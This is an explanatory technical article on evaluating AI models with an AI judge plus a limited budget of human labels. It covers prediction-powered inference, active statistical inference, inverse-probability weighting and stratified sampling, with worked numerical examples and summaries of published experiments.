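# Choosing Which Items Humans Label When an AI Judge Scores the Rest

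## Why choose which items humans label?

An AI judge is a model that scores another model's outputs in place of a human. For example, a developer might show it a question and a chatbot's answer and ask for the probability that the answer is correct. These scores are cheap enough to collect for every output in a test. But they are sometimes wrong, often in a consistent direction, and the only way to measure the error is to pay people to score some of the same outputs.

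A human label is a score from a rater or an expert, used as the truth in the evaluation. Labels are the expensive part, so a budget usually fixes their number in advance. The standard practice is uniform sampling, which gives every item the same chance of being labeled. Newer designs use the judge's scores to decide where the labels go. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) gives an item a higher chance of a label when the judge's expected error on it is larger. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) divides the items into groups, called strata, and samples each group separately. The reasoning behind both is that a label adds little where the judge is almost certainly right.

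### The setup

An evaluation pool is the set of items that the judge has scored and from which the evaluator draws items for human labeling. Each item x is a prompt together with the evaluated model's output. It has a judge score f(x), which the evaluator knows, and a human label y, which the evaluator learns only by paying for it. With N items in the pool, the target is the mean human score over all of them:

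θ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

If y is 1 for an acceptable output and 0 otherwise, θ is the share of acceptable outputs. That share can be accuracy on a question set, the fraction of safe replies to dangerous prompts, or the rate at which people prefer one model's answer to another's.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) study this problem on public datasets that humans have already fully labeled. They hide the labels, reveal only those for the items a method selects, and compare the resulting estimate with the true mean. One of their pools has 648 pairs of chatbot responses. Another set of pools has 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems, with human labels for whether the cited evidence supports each answer.

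### Two estimates that fall short

The judge's average over the pool estimates θ without any human labels, but it can be biased. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, express the bias of a pass/fail judge in terms of three numbers: b, the share of outputs that are truly good; p, the chance the judge passes a good output; and q, the chance it fails a bad one.

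judge's average − true score = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

Bad outputs that the judge passes raise its average score, and good outputs that it fails lower it. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good outputs and fails 60% of bad ones. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the errors add 4 points and subtract 4.5, so the judge's average is 89.5%, close to the true rate. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the same judge's errors add 16 points and subtract 3, so its average is 73%. The judge therefore shows a gap of 16.5 points between the models when the true gap is 30. Collecting more judge scores reduces random error but does not correct this bias.

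A judge with a good record doesn't remove the problem either. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues ranked ten leading models using Llama-3 70B's answers, 79% of which were correct, as the answer key. The resulting ranking was badly out of order. They also show that a judge that agrees with humans at rate r can have a bias as large as 1 − r in either direction, so a score from a judge with 90% agreement can be off by ten percentage points.

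Arawjo (2026) simulated rating-scale data in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and found that running significance tests directly on judge scores produced the most false positives when a standard agreement statistic was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range conventionally called "almost perfect". A judge can agree closely with human raters and still be consistently biased in one direction. When its scores are less noisy, that bias is easier to mistake for a real difference between models.

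The other simple estimate is the average of the human labels. It is unbiased under uniform sampling, but it is noisy. Its variance is Var(y)/n, where n is the number of labels, and for yes/no labels Var(y) equals θ(1 − θ). For a model that is right 90% of the time, 100 labels give a 95% margin of error of about ±6 points, which is too wide for comparing two good models. Getting to ±1 point takes roughly 3,500 labels. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, paid crowdworkers 40 cents for each answer they checked. At that price, 3,500 labels cost about $1,400 for one model on one task, and domain experts charge much more than crowdworkers.

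### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluator does not have to choose between the two. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a general way to combine a small set of trusted measurements with a large set of machine predictions. Boyeau (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, applied it to the evaluation of AI models. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the judge's average over the pool and then adds a correction, the average of y − f(x) on the human-labeled items:

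estimate = (judge's average over the pool) + (average of human label − judge score on labeled items)

Suppose the judge's average score over 10,000 outputs is 0.80. Humans label 200 of them, drawn uniformly at random. On those 200, the human average is 0.87 and the judge's is 0.79, so the judge is about 0.08 too harsh. Adding this to 0.80 gives a corrected estimate of 0.88. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the labeled items measure the judge's error directly.

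What the judge's quality does affect is the variance, which is approximately

Var(y − f)/n + Var(f)/N

The second term is tiny when the pool is large. The first has the same form as the variance of the human average, with the judge's error in place of the label. With a large pool, PPI therefore has lower variance than the human average if the judge's errors vary less than the labels do. A poor judge's errors can vary more than the labels, and then using the human labels alone is better.

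Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, dealt with this by adding a number λ, the correction weight, that sets how strongly the judge's scores enter:

estimate = (human average on labeled items) + λ × (judge's average over the pool − judge's average on labeled items)

At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is plain PPI. In the example above, λ = 0.5 would give 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.875. The term in brackets uses the judge's scores to measure whether the labeled sample is easier or harder than the pool as a whole, and λ sets how much of that difference is added to the estimate. Under uniform sampling the bracketed term has an expected value of zero, so any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased.

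For a large pool the variance times the number of labels is

Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y, f) + λ² Var(f)

which is smallest at λ = Cov(y, f)/Var(f). The evaluator estimates that value from the labeled items. With enough labels the resulting estimate is never less precise than the human average. With very few, the estimated λ is itself erratic, and for this reason Arawjo's software refuses to report PPI results on fewer than 15 labels.

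### How many labels the judge saves

Substituting the best λ into the variance gives Var(y)(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between judge scores and human labels across items. This leads to a convenient measure of what a judge is worth. The label-saving factor is the variance of the plain human-label average divided by the variance of the estimator in question at the same number of labels. A factor of 2 means that half the labels suffice. Under uniform sampling from a large pool, PPI with the best λ has a factor of

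1 / (1 − ρ²)

When the correlation is low, the judge saves few labels. A correlation of 0.3 gives a factor of 1.10, which saves about one label in eleven. A correlation of 0.6 gives 1.56, and the factor reaches 2 at 0.71 and passes 5 at 0.9. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, where the simulated gain averaged 1.57, and advises against using the judge when ρ² is below 0.2. The gain is also smaller when the pool is a modest sample and the evaluator wants the average over all the prompts users might send. With ρ² = 0.36, 1,000 judge-scored items and 100 labels, the factor falls from 1.56 to 1.48.

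Real judges fall in the lower part of this range. Liu and colleagues used models from Mistral and Qwen to judge pairs of chatbot responses, and used human labels for a quarter of the pairs. Across eight combinations of dataset, target and judge, correcting the human average with judge scores reduced its mean squared error to between 0.62 and 0.95 of the original, which corresponds to label-saving factors of roughly 1.06 to 1.6.

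A made-up pool shows where such numbers come from. In the example pool, the judge is confident on 80% of the items, and on those the evaluated model is right 98% of the time. On the remaining 20% the judge is unsure, and there the model is right half the time. The true score is

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.884

The pool is very large, and the judge's scores have perfect calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the model is right: 0.98 for every confident item and 0.50 for every unsure one. For human labels alone, variance times number of labels is 0.884 × 0.116 = 0.1025. For PPI under uniform sampling, what remains is the variation that the judge cannot predict:

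0.8 × (0.98 × 0.02) + 0.2 × (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.0157 + 0.0500 = 0.0657

The label-saving factor is 0.1025/0.0657 = 1.56, which matches the value implied by the correlation of 0.6 between these scores and the human labels. An evaluator who would have bought 400 labels can get the same precision from 256.

The best λ here is 1, because calibrated scores need no rescaling. If the same judge instead returned only verdicts, 1 for every confident item and 0 for every unsure one, its average over the pool would be 0.80, more than eight points too low. Plain PPI removes that bias, but its estimate is noisier than one from human labels alone. Setting λ to 0.48 recovers the whole gain from the calibrated scores, because the verdicts separate the two kinds of item as well as the probabilities did.

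| Estimator on the example pool, uniform sampling | Variance × number of labels | Label-saving factor | 95% margin with 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.1025 | 1 | ±3.1 points |
| PPI, calibrated scores, λ = 1 | 0.0657 | 1.56 | ±2.5 points |
| PPI, bare verdicts, λ = 1 | 0.1089 | 0.94 | ±3.2 points |
| PPI, bare verdicts, λ = 0.48 | 0.0657 | 1.56 | ±2.5 points |

Better formulas will not raise the factor much. For pass/fail scores, Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimator using the same uniformly drawn labels and judge scores has a lower variance than PPI with the best λ. They also proved that the factor cannot exceed 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. To get more from the same budget, an evaluator needs a better judge or a different way of choosing which items humans label.

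In the example pool, the unsure items make up a fifth of the pool but contribute 0.0500 of the remaining variance of 0.0657, or 76%, which suggests sampling them more heavily. Uniform sampling uses four labels out of five on the other items, where a human will nearly always confirm the judge's prediction. Judges are commonly uneven in this way. Fisch and colleagues point out that a judge may reliably grade answers to a question such as what the capital of France is, but do poorly on how best to cook a hamburger.

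### Why labeling only the doubtful items fails

Sending humans only the doubtful items gives a biased estimate, because those items are harder than the rest and their average doesn't represent the whole pool. In the example pool, the human average settles at 0.50 when the true score is 0.884, and every further label makes the evaluator more certain of the wrong answer.

Subtler versions of the mistake also occur in small cases. For example, with five outputs, the judge might give A, B and C a 0.9 probability of being acceptable and D and E a probability of 0.5. If humans would accept A, B and D and reject C and E, the true score is 3/5 = 0.6, and the judge is confident but wrong about C.

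An evaluator who labels only D and E and averages the two labels gets 0.5. Using the judge's scores for the other three gives (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1 + 0)/5 = 0.74. Applying the ordinary PPI formula with labels for D and E also gives 0.74, because the judge's average is 0.74 and its errors on D and E happen to cancel, so the correction is zero. Neither calculation could reveal the mistake on C, because C had no chance of being labeled. PPI's guarantee depends on random selection, and Arawjo tells researchers that random sampling "is not optional" for this reason.

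The repair is to give every item some chance of a label and weight each label in inverse proportion to that chance. The labeling probability π(x) is the chance that item x goes to a human. The evaluator sets it before seeing the label, then in effect flips a weighted coin for each item. A label obtained with probability 0.2 gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, since it stands in for about five similar items, four of which went unlabeled. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

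Zrnic and Candès apply the weights to the judge's errors. An unlabeled item contributes its judge score f(x) to the estimate. A labeled item contributes

f(x) + (y − f(x)) / π(x)

and the estimate is the average contribution over the whole pool. In the five-item case, let A, B and C each have a 0.2 chance of a label and D and E a 0.5 chance, for 1.6 labels on average.

| Item | Judge score | Human label | π(x) | Contribution if labeled | Contribution if not | Average contribution |
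|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | −3.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| E | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For C, the average is 0.2 × (−3.6) + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0, which is its human label. The average equals the human label in every row, so the estimate averages 0.6 over repeated draws. This is true however wrong the judge's scores are, because the weighted correction cancels f(x) on average.

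A single draw is another matter. If the coin picks C and D, the estimate is (0.9 + 0.9 − 3.6 + 1.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.04. With five items that is absurd, and it shows what weighting leaves unsolved. Zrnic and Candès give the variance as

(1/N) × { Var(y) + average of (y − f)² × (1/π − 1) }

The second part of the variance comes from leaving some items unlabeled. It is small when π is high wherever the judge makes large errors, and very large when an item with a large error has a small π. In the five-item case, item C alone accounts for 85% of it. Giving all five items the same 0.32 chance of a label would use the same 1.6 labels on average and cut this part of the variance by about a quarter. Weighting therefore keeps the estimate unbiased when items are labeled selectively, but the efficiency of selective labeling depends on how well the judge's uncertainty tracks its errors.

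When π is the same for every item, sampling is uniform and the estimator is PPI with λ = 1. The evaluator can also choose a π that varies across items.

### Where the ideas come from

Very few of these methods are new. *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) compared random sampling within strata with purposive selection, in which an investigator picks the units by judgment. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) credit the paper with a pivotal role in applying sampling theory to large-scale surveys, but note a dispute over who first found some of the basic results. Neyman allocation gives each stratum a share of the sample proportional to its size times the standard deviation within it. In 1952, Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the weighted estimator for samples with unequal selection probabilities. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that PPI's formula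 for a mean is the difference estimator from survey statistics.

Researchers applied this idea to language-model evaluation before they used AI judges. In 2018, automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE mostly counted the words an output shared with a reference text. Chaganty and colleagues collected 10,000 human judgments of summaries and answers and used them to correct such metrics, with a method essentially equivalent to PPI with a tuned λ. The label-saving factor was between 1.08 and 1.15, which reduced labeling costs by 7 to 13%.

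They traced the poor result to two causes. One was the metrics. For one question-answering system the correlation between ROUGE and human judgment across individual answers was 0.31, and of 1,455 distinct answers, 56% were correct and yet scored below 0.5. The other was disagreement among the human raters. If γ is the variance due to rater noise divided by the variance of true quality across items, the label-saving factor becomes

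(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

which reduces to the earlier formula when γ is zero. On the question-answering task γ was about 0.95, so even a perfect metric would have had a factor of only about 2. With a correlation of 0.31 the formula gives 1.05. Had the raters been free of noise, the existing metrics would have reached factors of 1.42 to 1.69.

Chaganty and colleagues also proved that no unbiased estimator built from the same metric and the same random sample of labels could do better in the worst case. They then reexamined their assumptions for ways around this limit. One possibility was that a metric with calibrated confidence estimates might let an evaluator sample more adaptively.

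## How does active statistical inference pick items?

Weighting each label by the inverse of its labeling probability keeps the estimate unbiased for any set of positive probabilities, so the evaluator can choose the probabilities that minimize variance. Zrnic and Candès derive these probabilities, which depend on the judge's errors. Those errors are unknown before labeling, so in practice active statistical inference replaces them with an estimate of the judge's uncertainty.

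### The estimator and its variance

Each item contributes its judge score f(x), plus the weighted correction (y − f(x))/π(x) if a human labels it. The estimate is the average contribution over the pool. The evaluator must set π(x) without knowing y, but π(x) can depend on anything else, including the prompt, the judge's score and the labels already collected for other items.

The coin flip for an item, counted as 1 if a human labels it and 0 if not, has a variance of π(1 − π). The estimator multiplies the flip by (y − f)/π, so each flip adds a variance of (y − f)² × (1/π − 1). Adding the variation in the true labels gives the formula from the previous section:

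variance = (1/N) × { Var(y) + average of (y − f)² × (1/π − 1) }

The first term, Var(y)/N, would remain even if humans labeled the entire pool. It measures how far the pool's average may be from the average over all prompts users might send, so an evaluator who cares only about this pool can drop it.

In the second term, the factor 1/π − 1 is 0 for an item certain to get a label, 1 for an item with a 50% chance, and 99 for an item with a 1% chance. This factor multiplies the judge's squared error, so an item that the judge scores perfectly adds nothing to the term, no matter how small its π is.

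### The best labeling probabilities

Before labeling an item, an evaluator could know at most its expected squared error, u(x), which is the average of (y − f)² over items that look like x. The labeling probabilities π(x) affect the variance only through the average of u(x)/π(x), so the task is to minimize that average while the probabilities add up to the budget of n labels.

Suppose the evaluator raises π slightly for one item and lowers it by the same amount for another. The raised item's share of the variance falls at a rate of u/π², and the lowered item's share rises at its own rate of u/π². If the two rates differ, a swap in the right direction reduces the total. At the optimum no swap helps, so u/π² is the same for every item, which means

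π(x) ∝ √u(x)

An item with four times the expected squared error should have twice the chance of a label.

Substituting this rule into the variance shows what selection is worth. With a very large pool, the variance times the number of labels is E[u] under uniform sampling and (E[√u])² under the best rule, where E is the average over the pool. The gain from selection is therefore

E[u] / (E[√u])²

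This equals 1 + (standard deviation of √u / mean of √u)². The gain depends only on how unevenly the judge's errors are spread across items. If the expected error is the same on every item, the gain is 1 and selection does not help, whether the judge is good or bad. Halving all the errors makes the estimate more precise but does not change the gain from selection. For selection to halve the number of labels, the standard deviation of √u has to be as large as its mean.

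In the example pool, u is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 on the confident items and 0.25 on the unsure ones, so √u is 0.14 and 0.50. Its average is

0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.112 + 0.100 = 0.212

The best rule assigns 0.112/0.212, or 53%, of the labels to the confident group, compared with 80% under uniform sampling. The variance multiplied by the number of labels falls from 0.0657 under PPI with uniform sampling to 0.212² = 0.0449, a reduction by a factor of 1.46. Compared with human labels alone, the label-saving factor is 0.1025/0.0449 = 2.28. An evaluation that needs 400 labels without the AI judge therefore needs 256 using PPI with uniform sampling and 175 using PPI with the best rule.

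More than half the labels still go to items on which the judge is 98% sure, because there are four times as many of them and the judge's errors on them are rare but large.

### The batch procedure

If the judge stays fixed, the evaluator can set all the probabilities at once:

1. Give each item an uncertainty score. For binary labels this is twice the smaller class probability, 2 × min(p, 1 − p), which runs from 0 when the judge is certain to 1 at even odds. With K classes it is K/(K − 1) times one minus the largest class probability. For numeric labels, train a second model on past human-labeled items to predict the size of the judge's error, |y − f(x)|. Those items should be different from the ones used to train the judge, which would make its errors look too small.
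2. Multiply all the scores by a constant so that they add up to n, the budget. These are the provisional labeling probabilities.
3. Mix them with uniform sampling. The final probability is (1 − τ) times the provisional one plus τ times n/N, for some τ between 0 and 1.
4. Flip a coin for each item with its final probability, and send the selected items to humans.
5. Average the contributions. The 95% interval is the estimate ± 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by √N.

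When they have past labels, Zrnic and Candès choose the mixing weight τ that would have given the lowest variance on those labels. Otherwise, they usually set τ to 0.5. They say mixing protects against cases where the judge's stated uncertainty is almost zero but its score is badly wrong. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) estimates the best rule along a path of sampling rules that all use the same budget.

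Mixing also matters when the judge's confidence is perfectly accurate, because the binary score in step 1 leaves out the square root. For a calibrated probability p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), so the best score is √(p(1 − p)). *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) mentions this version as an alternative, but its experiments use 2 × min(p, 1 − p). In the example pool, an unsure item is 3.6 times as likely to get a label as a confident one under the square-root score, and 25 times as likely under 2 × min(p, 1 − p).

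| Sampling rule on the example pool | Share of labels on confident items | Variance × number of labels | Label-saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (PPI) | 80% | 0.0657 | 1.56 |
| √(p(1 − p)), the best rule | 53% | 0.0449 | 2.28 |
| 2 × min(p, 1 − p), no mixing | 14% | 0.1025 | 1.00 |
| 2 × min(p, 1 − p), half uniform | 47% | 0.0456 | 2.25 |

Without mixing, the procedure is no better than ignoring the judge. The factor of exactly 1.00 is not a coincidence of these numbers. When calibrated scores are all 0.5 or higher, the variance times labels is

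E[2(1 − p)] × E[p(1 − p) / (2(1 − p))] = 2(1 − θ) × θ/2 = θ(1 − θ)

which is the figure for human labels alone. With half the probability spread uniformly, the same score comes within about 1% of the best possible factor.

Mixing helps because each AI mistake that humans find moves the estimate less. With 400 labels and a pool of 10,000 items, the unmixed rule gives each confident item a 0.7% chance of a label and a weight of 145. Humans check about 55 confident items and find about one mistake, which moves the estimate by 1.4 points. After mixing, humans check about 188 confident items with a weight of 43 each, and a mistake moves the estimate by 0.4 points.

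### The sequential procedure

In the sequential version, the evaluator goes through the pool one item at a time and retrains the judge on each batch of B new labels, so the judge can learn from its errors, which a fixed judge cannot do. Before each item, the current judge gives a score and an uncertainty, and the evaluator uses these to set π and then flips the coin. Each item's contribution uses the judge as it stood before that item's label arrived, so it is still right on average.

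Nobody knows in advance how uncertain later versions of the judge will be, so Zrnic and Candès spread the labeling budget evenly over the pool. With 400 labels for 10,000 items, the evaluator can use up to 40 on the first 1,000. The provisional probability of labeling an item is the smaller of the scaled uncertainty and the unused allowance, kept between 0 and 1. If the judge's uncertainty is always low, much of the budget would go unused, so the accumulated allowance is periodically used regardless of uncertainty. The final step is mixing with τ = 0.5.

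The confidence intervals for this version assume that the judge and the sampling rule stabilize as labels accumulate. An appendix adapts the method to anytime-valid intervals.

### What the original experiments found

Zrnic and Candès tested the batch procedure on three datasets with known labels. They hid the labels, revealed only the ones each method selected, and repeated this 1,000 times with a target coverage of 90%. They compared active inference with human labels alone and with plain PPI under uniform sampling. Plain PPI used the same predictions as active inference, so the difference between the two comes from selection.

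The first dataset was a Pew Research Center survey, taken after the 2020 US presidential election, that asked whether people approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's political messaging. A model trained on half of the respondents predicted the other half's answers from age, education, party and similar background information. The second dataset was Californian census data, used to estimate the relationship between age and income, controlling for sex. The third was used to estimate the odds ratio between phosphorylation, a chemical modification of proteins, and disordered regions in their structure. Here, predictions from the protein-structure model AlphaFold replaced costly laboratory measurements.

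All the methods had roughly the intended coverage. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two. If active inference needs 15% as many labels as the human-only design and 75% as many as PPI, then PPI needs 20% as many labels as the human-only design.

| Target | Labels saved over human labels alone | Labels saved over PPI with uniform sampling | Implied saving from PPI without selection |
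|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging | over 85% | about 25% | about 80% |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% | about 60% |
| Age and income | about 80% | over 60% | about 50% |
| Protein odds ratio | over 75% | 20–25% | about two thirds |

For the surveys and the proteins, most of the saving came from having good predictions, and selection then removed a further fifth to a quarter of the labels. Judging by the gain formula, the census saving was much larger probably because the labeling probabilities were more uneven. Incomes are numeric, and errors in predicting them can differ enormously in size. The target is also a regression coefficient, for which the best rule multiplies each person's expected error by how strongly their income affects the coefficient. A model's pass rate is an average of binary labels, like the survey estimates, so a saving of about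 25% is the more relevant figure for most evaluations.

None of these predictors was a language model grading outputs. The survey and census models were also trained on thousands of labeled examples of the same task, which an evaluator with a new test rarely has.

The sequential experiments started with much weaker predictors. For the survey, the initial model was trained on only 10 labeled examples, then retrained after every 100 new answers. Active inference with retraining saved around 30 to 35% of the labels compared with PPI, and 40 to 45% compared with active inference without retraining. These figures imply that selecting items with the poor initial model alone required about a sixth more labels than PPI, which samples uniformly.

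The PPI baseline in that comparison never retrained its model, so the 30 to 35% saving reflects both better predictions and better selection. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran the public code on the same survey, changing only τ. Fully uniform sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than the default τ of 0.5, and the pattern was similar on two other real datasets and a synthetic one. The survey results average only 10 runs, but they suggest that most of the sequential gain came from retraining rather than from the choice of items.

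### Using confidence stated by a language model

A language model can report its own uncertainty, so no purpose-built predictor is needed. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to label texts and then, in a second prompt, to give the probability that its label was right. They preferred this stated confidence to the model's output token probabilities because training on human feedback can make the latter overconfident.

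Active statistical inference trains a small model to predict GPT-4o's squared error from its stated confidence, and updates that model after every 50 to 100 human labels. The probability that a human labels an item is proportional to the square root of the predicted error, which follows the theoretical rule more closely than 2 × min(p, 1 − p) does. A stated confidence of 0.9 when accuracy is really 70% therefore does no harm, as long as lower confidence still goes with more errors. The method also tunes the correction weight λ so that poor labels from GPT-4o count for less.

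The tests covered the politeness of 5,480 online requests, the stance of 2,300 headlines on global warming, and the political leaning of 2,000 news articles. GPT-4o agreed only moderately with the human raters, but in all three tests its accuracy rose with its stated confidence. The table gives the results for 500 human labels, averaged over 100 trials, as label-saving factors.

| Target | Confidence-guided sampling, tuned λ | Uniform sampling, λ = 1 |
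|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging words on politeness | 1.30 | 0.83 |
| Effect of "we" and "our" on politeness | 4.19 | 0.92 |
| Odds ratio for stance on global warming | 2.03 | 1.14 |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 1.30 | 1.21 |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 1.64 | 1.61 |

These comparisons overstate the value of selection because the uniform baseline fixes λ at 1. This is why the baseline can do worse than human labels alone. Tuning λ would have improved it without changing which items humans labeled. In a further test on the stance data, Gligorić and colleagues added random noise to the confidence scores, and the method still outperformed the baseline, which they attribute to λ.

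The factor of 4.19 also has another likely source. For the two politeness effects, the labeling probability depends on both GPT-4o's confidence and how much a text influences the coefficient. Such a rule can favor texts containing the words in question, and an evaluator could favor those texts without an AI judge.

The two shares of articles are the estimates most similar to a pass rate. For these, confidence-guided sampling with a tuned λ was as precise as the untuned uniform design would be with 8% and 2% more labels. Stated confidence can guide selection, but on these tasks it didn't separate easy items from hard ones well enough to save many labels.

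### Getting an exact number of labels

Independent coin flips produce a random number of labels. With an expected 400, the actual number is typically off by up to 20, which is awkward when the budget is fixed. This variation can also make the estimate noisier. Suppose the judge is 0.08 too harsh on average and sampling is uniform. The estimator adds up the errors on the labeled items and divides by 400, the expected number. If 420 items are labeled, the correction is 5% too large and the estimate is 0.004 too high.

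Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, remove this noise with a method from survey sampling. They redraw the whole set of coin flips until exactly n items are selected, after adjusting the coins so that each item keeps its intended labeling probability. They prove that in large samples, the variance is never higher than with independent flips, whatever the labeling probabilities. For an average score, the two methods have equal variance when the judge is right on average for every type of item. The fixed-size method has an advantage when the judge is biased, as AI judges often are.

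Wu and colleagues get an exact count with a different method, which chooses one item at a time from everything still unlabeled. Half of the probability is spread uniformly and half in proportion to uncertainty. After each label, the judge can update and every remaining item gets a new probability. The original sequential procedure can't do this because it never returns to an item it skips. They also quantify the benefit for an idealized case in which the sampler knows the size of every error and labels a small fraction of the pool. Let b be the sum of the judge's signed errors divided by the sum of their absolute sizes. The variance with independent coin flips is then 1/(1 − b²) times the variance with their method. If 80% of the total error lies in one direction, b is 0.6 and the ratio is 1.56.

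In tests on seven real datasets, the method was more efficient than the original sequential procedure at every budget on five. Two of those five measured how accurately about 2,200 language models answered benchmark questions. The method beat PPI with uniform sampling on only four of the seven. On the other three, updating the predictor after each label had made the predictor worse, and freezing it put the method ahead of PPI on all three.

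The paper's comparison with human labels alone is less informative, because that baseline also chose items by coin flips and divided by the expected number of labels. For a pass rate of θ, the baseline has a variance of about θ/n, while an ordinary average has a variance of θ(1 − θ)/n. In the example pool, the baseline's variance is 8.6 times as large, so a method could easily have a lower variance than the baseline and still have a higher variance than an ordinary average.

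*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends active inference to quantities that average over pairs or larger groups of items.

### How active testing differs

Active testing, which developed separately in machine learning, estimates only the average loss of one fixed model on one fixed test pool. The loss might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Active statistical inference can also estimate regression coefficients, quantiles and other properties of the population the pool was drawn from.

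The evaluator draws items one at a time without replacement. When the m-th of M labels goes to an item that had probability Q of being drawn, its loss gets the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)Q) − 1)

At that point N − m + 1 items remain. If all are equally likely to be picked, the last bracket is zero, every weight is 1, and the estimate is the ordinary average. In a large pool, an item with twice the uniform chance of being picked gets a weight of about one half.

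In its original form, active testing uses predictions to choose items but not to compute the estimate. The best Q is therefore proportional to the expected size of the loss, so the method favors items that the evaluated model probably got wrong. Active inference instead favors items that the judge probably scored wrongly. If the judge is nearly certain that an answer is wrong, active testing has a human check it, while active inference mostly relies on the judge's score.

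Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, bring active testing closer to active inference. They adjust each observed loss by subtracting λ times the difference between the item's predicted loss and the average predicted loss over the pool. These differences average to zero, so the estimate stays unbiased for a fixed λ. They choose items by the expected size of this adjusted loss. On the example pool, with the error rate as the target, original active testing has a label-saving factor of 2.0. Adding the judge's scores with λ = 0.5, one of the fixed values they suggest, raises it to 2.27, almost the same as the 2.28 from active inference.

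The experiments used tabular regression and image classification, with 500 labels and 1,000 trials each. The new method usually had a lower median squared error than random sampling and earlier forms of active testing. On the image datasets, original active testing did worse than random sampling, probably because the model that guided selection predicted the losses poorly. Subtracting predicted losses made the estimate less sensitive to that problem because bad weights had smaller residuals to magnify. The new method did better than one version of active inference and about as well as the batch version.

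Wu and colleagues compared the active-testing estimator with their own method on the same seven datasets. Their method was more efficient at most budgets on four datasets, but less efficient at every budget on the other three, where updating had damaged the predictor. The active-testing estimator was less exposed to this damage because, in that comparison, it used the updated predictions only to choose items and kept the original predictions in the estimate.

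## How does stratified sampling by judge score work?

In stratified sampling, the evaluator sorts the pool into a few groups, or strata, of items with similar judge scores, decides how many labels each stratum gets, and draws that many items from it at random. This is coarser than active statistical inference, which gives every item its own labeling probability. Fisch and colleagues combined stratified sampling, an old survey design, with prediction-powered inference (PPI). Their method, stratified PPI, can gain precision from the strata themselves, from a separate correction weight in each stratum, and from giving some strata a larger share of the labels than their share of the pool.

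### The procedure

1. Divide the pool into K strata, using only what is known before labeling. If the judge gives just a few distinct scores, each score can be a stratum. Otherwise, cut the range of scores so that every stratum holds the same number of items.
2. Fix the number of labels, n_k, for each stratum. Proportional allocation sets n_k to w_k × n, where w_k is the stratum's share of the pool and n is the budget.
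3. Draw n_k items uniformly at random from stratum k and send them to humans.
4. Compute a PPI estimate within each stratum, with its own correction weight λ_k.
5. Average the K estimates, weighting each by w_k.

Written out, the estimate of the mean is

estimate = Σ w_k × { ȳ_k + λ_k × (F_k − f̄_k) }

where ȳ_k and f̄_k are the average human label and average judge score on the labeled items in stratum k, and F_k is the judge's average over the whole stratum. When the strata are large, the variance is

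variance = Σ w_k² × Var_k(y − λ_k f) / n_k

where Var_k is the variance within stratum k. The best λ_k is Cov_k(y, f)/Var_k(f), the same ratio as in ordinary PPI but computed inside the stratum. The 95% interval is the estimate ± 1.96 times the square root of this variance, which the evaluator estimates from the labeled items.

Setting every λ_k to zero gives the stratified human mean, which uses the judge's scores only to form the strata. With 400 labels and proportional allocation in the example pool, 320 labels go to the confident items and 80 to the unsure ones. If humans accept 313 of the 320 and 42 of the 80, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.978 + 0.2 × 0.525 = 0.8875, with a margin of ±2.5 points.

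### Why strata do no harm in large samples

Under proportional allocation, the variance times the number of labels is the average of Var_k(y − λf) over the strata. For uniform PPI with the same λ, it is the variance of y − λf over the whole pool, which has two parts:

Var(y − λf) = Σ w_k Var_k(y − λf) + Σ w_k (d_k − d)²

Here d_k is the average of y − λf in stratum k, and d is its average over the pool. Stratified sampling keeps the first part and drops the second. The second part is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, and tuning λ_k separately in each stratum can only lower the first part. Stratified PPI therefore never has a higher asymptotic variance than unstratified PPI, however badly the evaluator chooses the strata. If d_k is the same in every stratum, dividing the pool gains nothing.

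The second part comes from chance in which items are drawn. A uniform sample of 400 from the example pool contains 80 unsure items on average, but the actual number is typically off by about 8, and every extra unsure item lowers the human average. Stratified sampling removes this variation by drawing exactly 80 unsure items every time.

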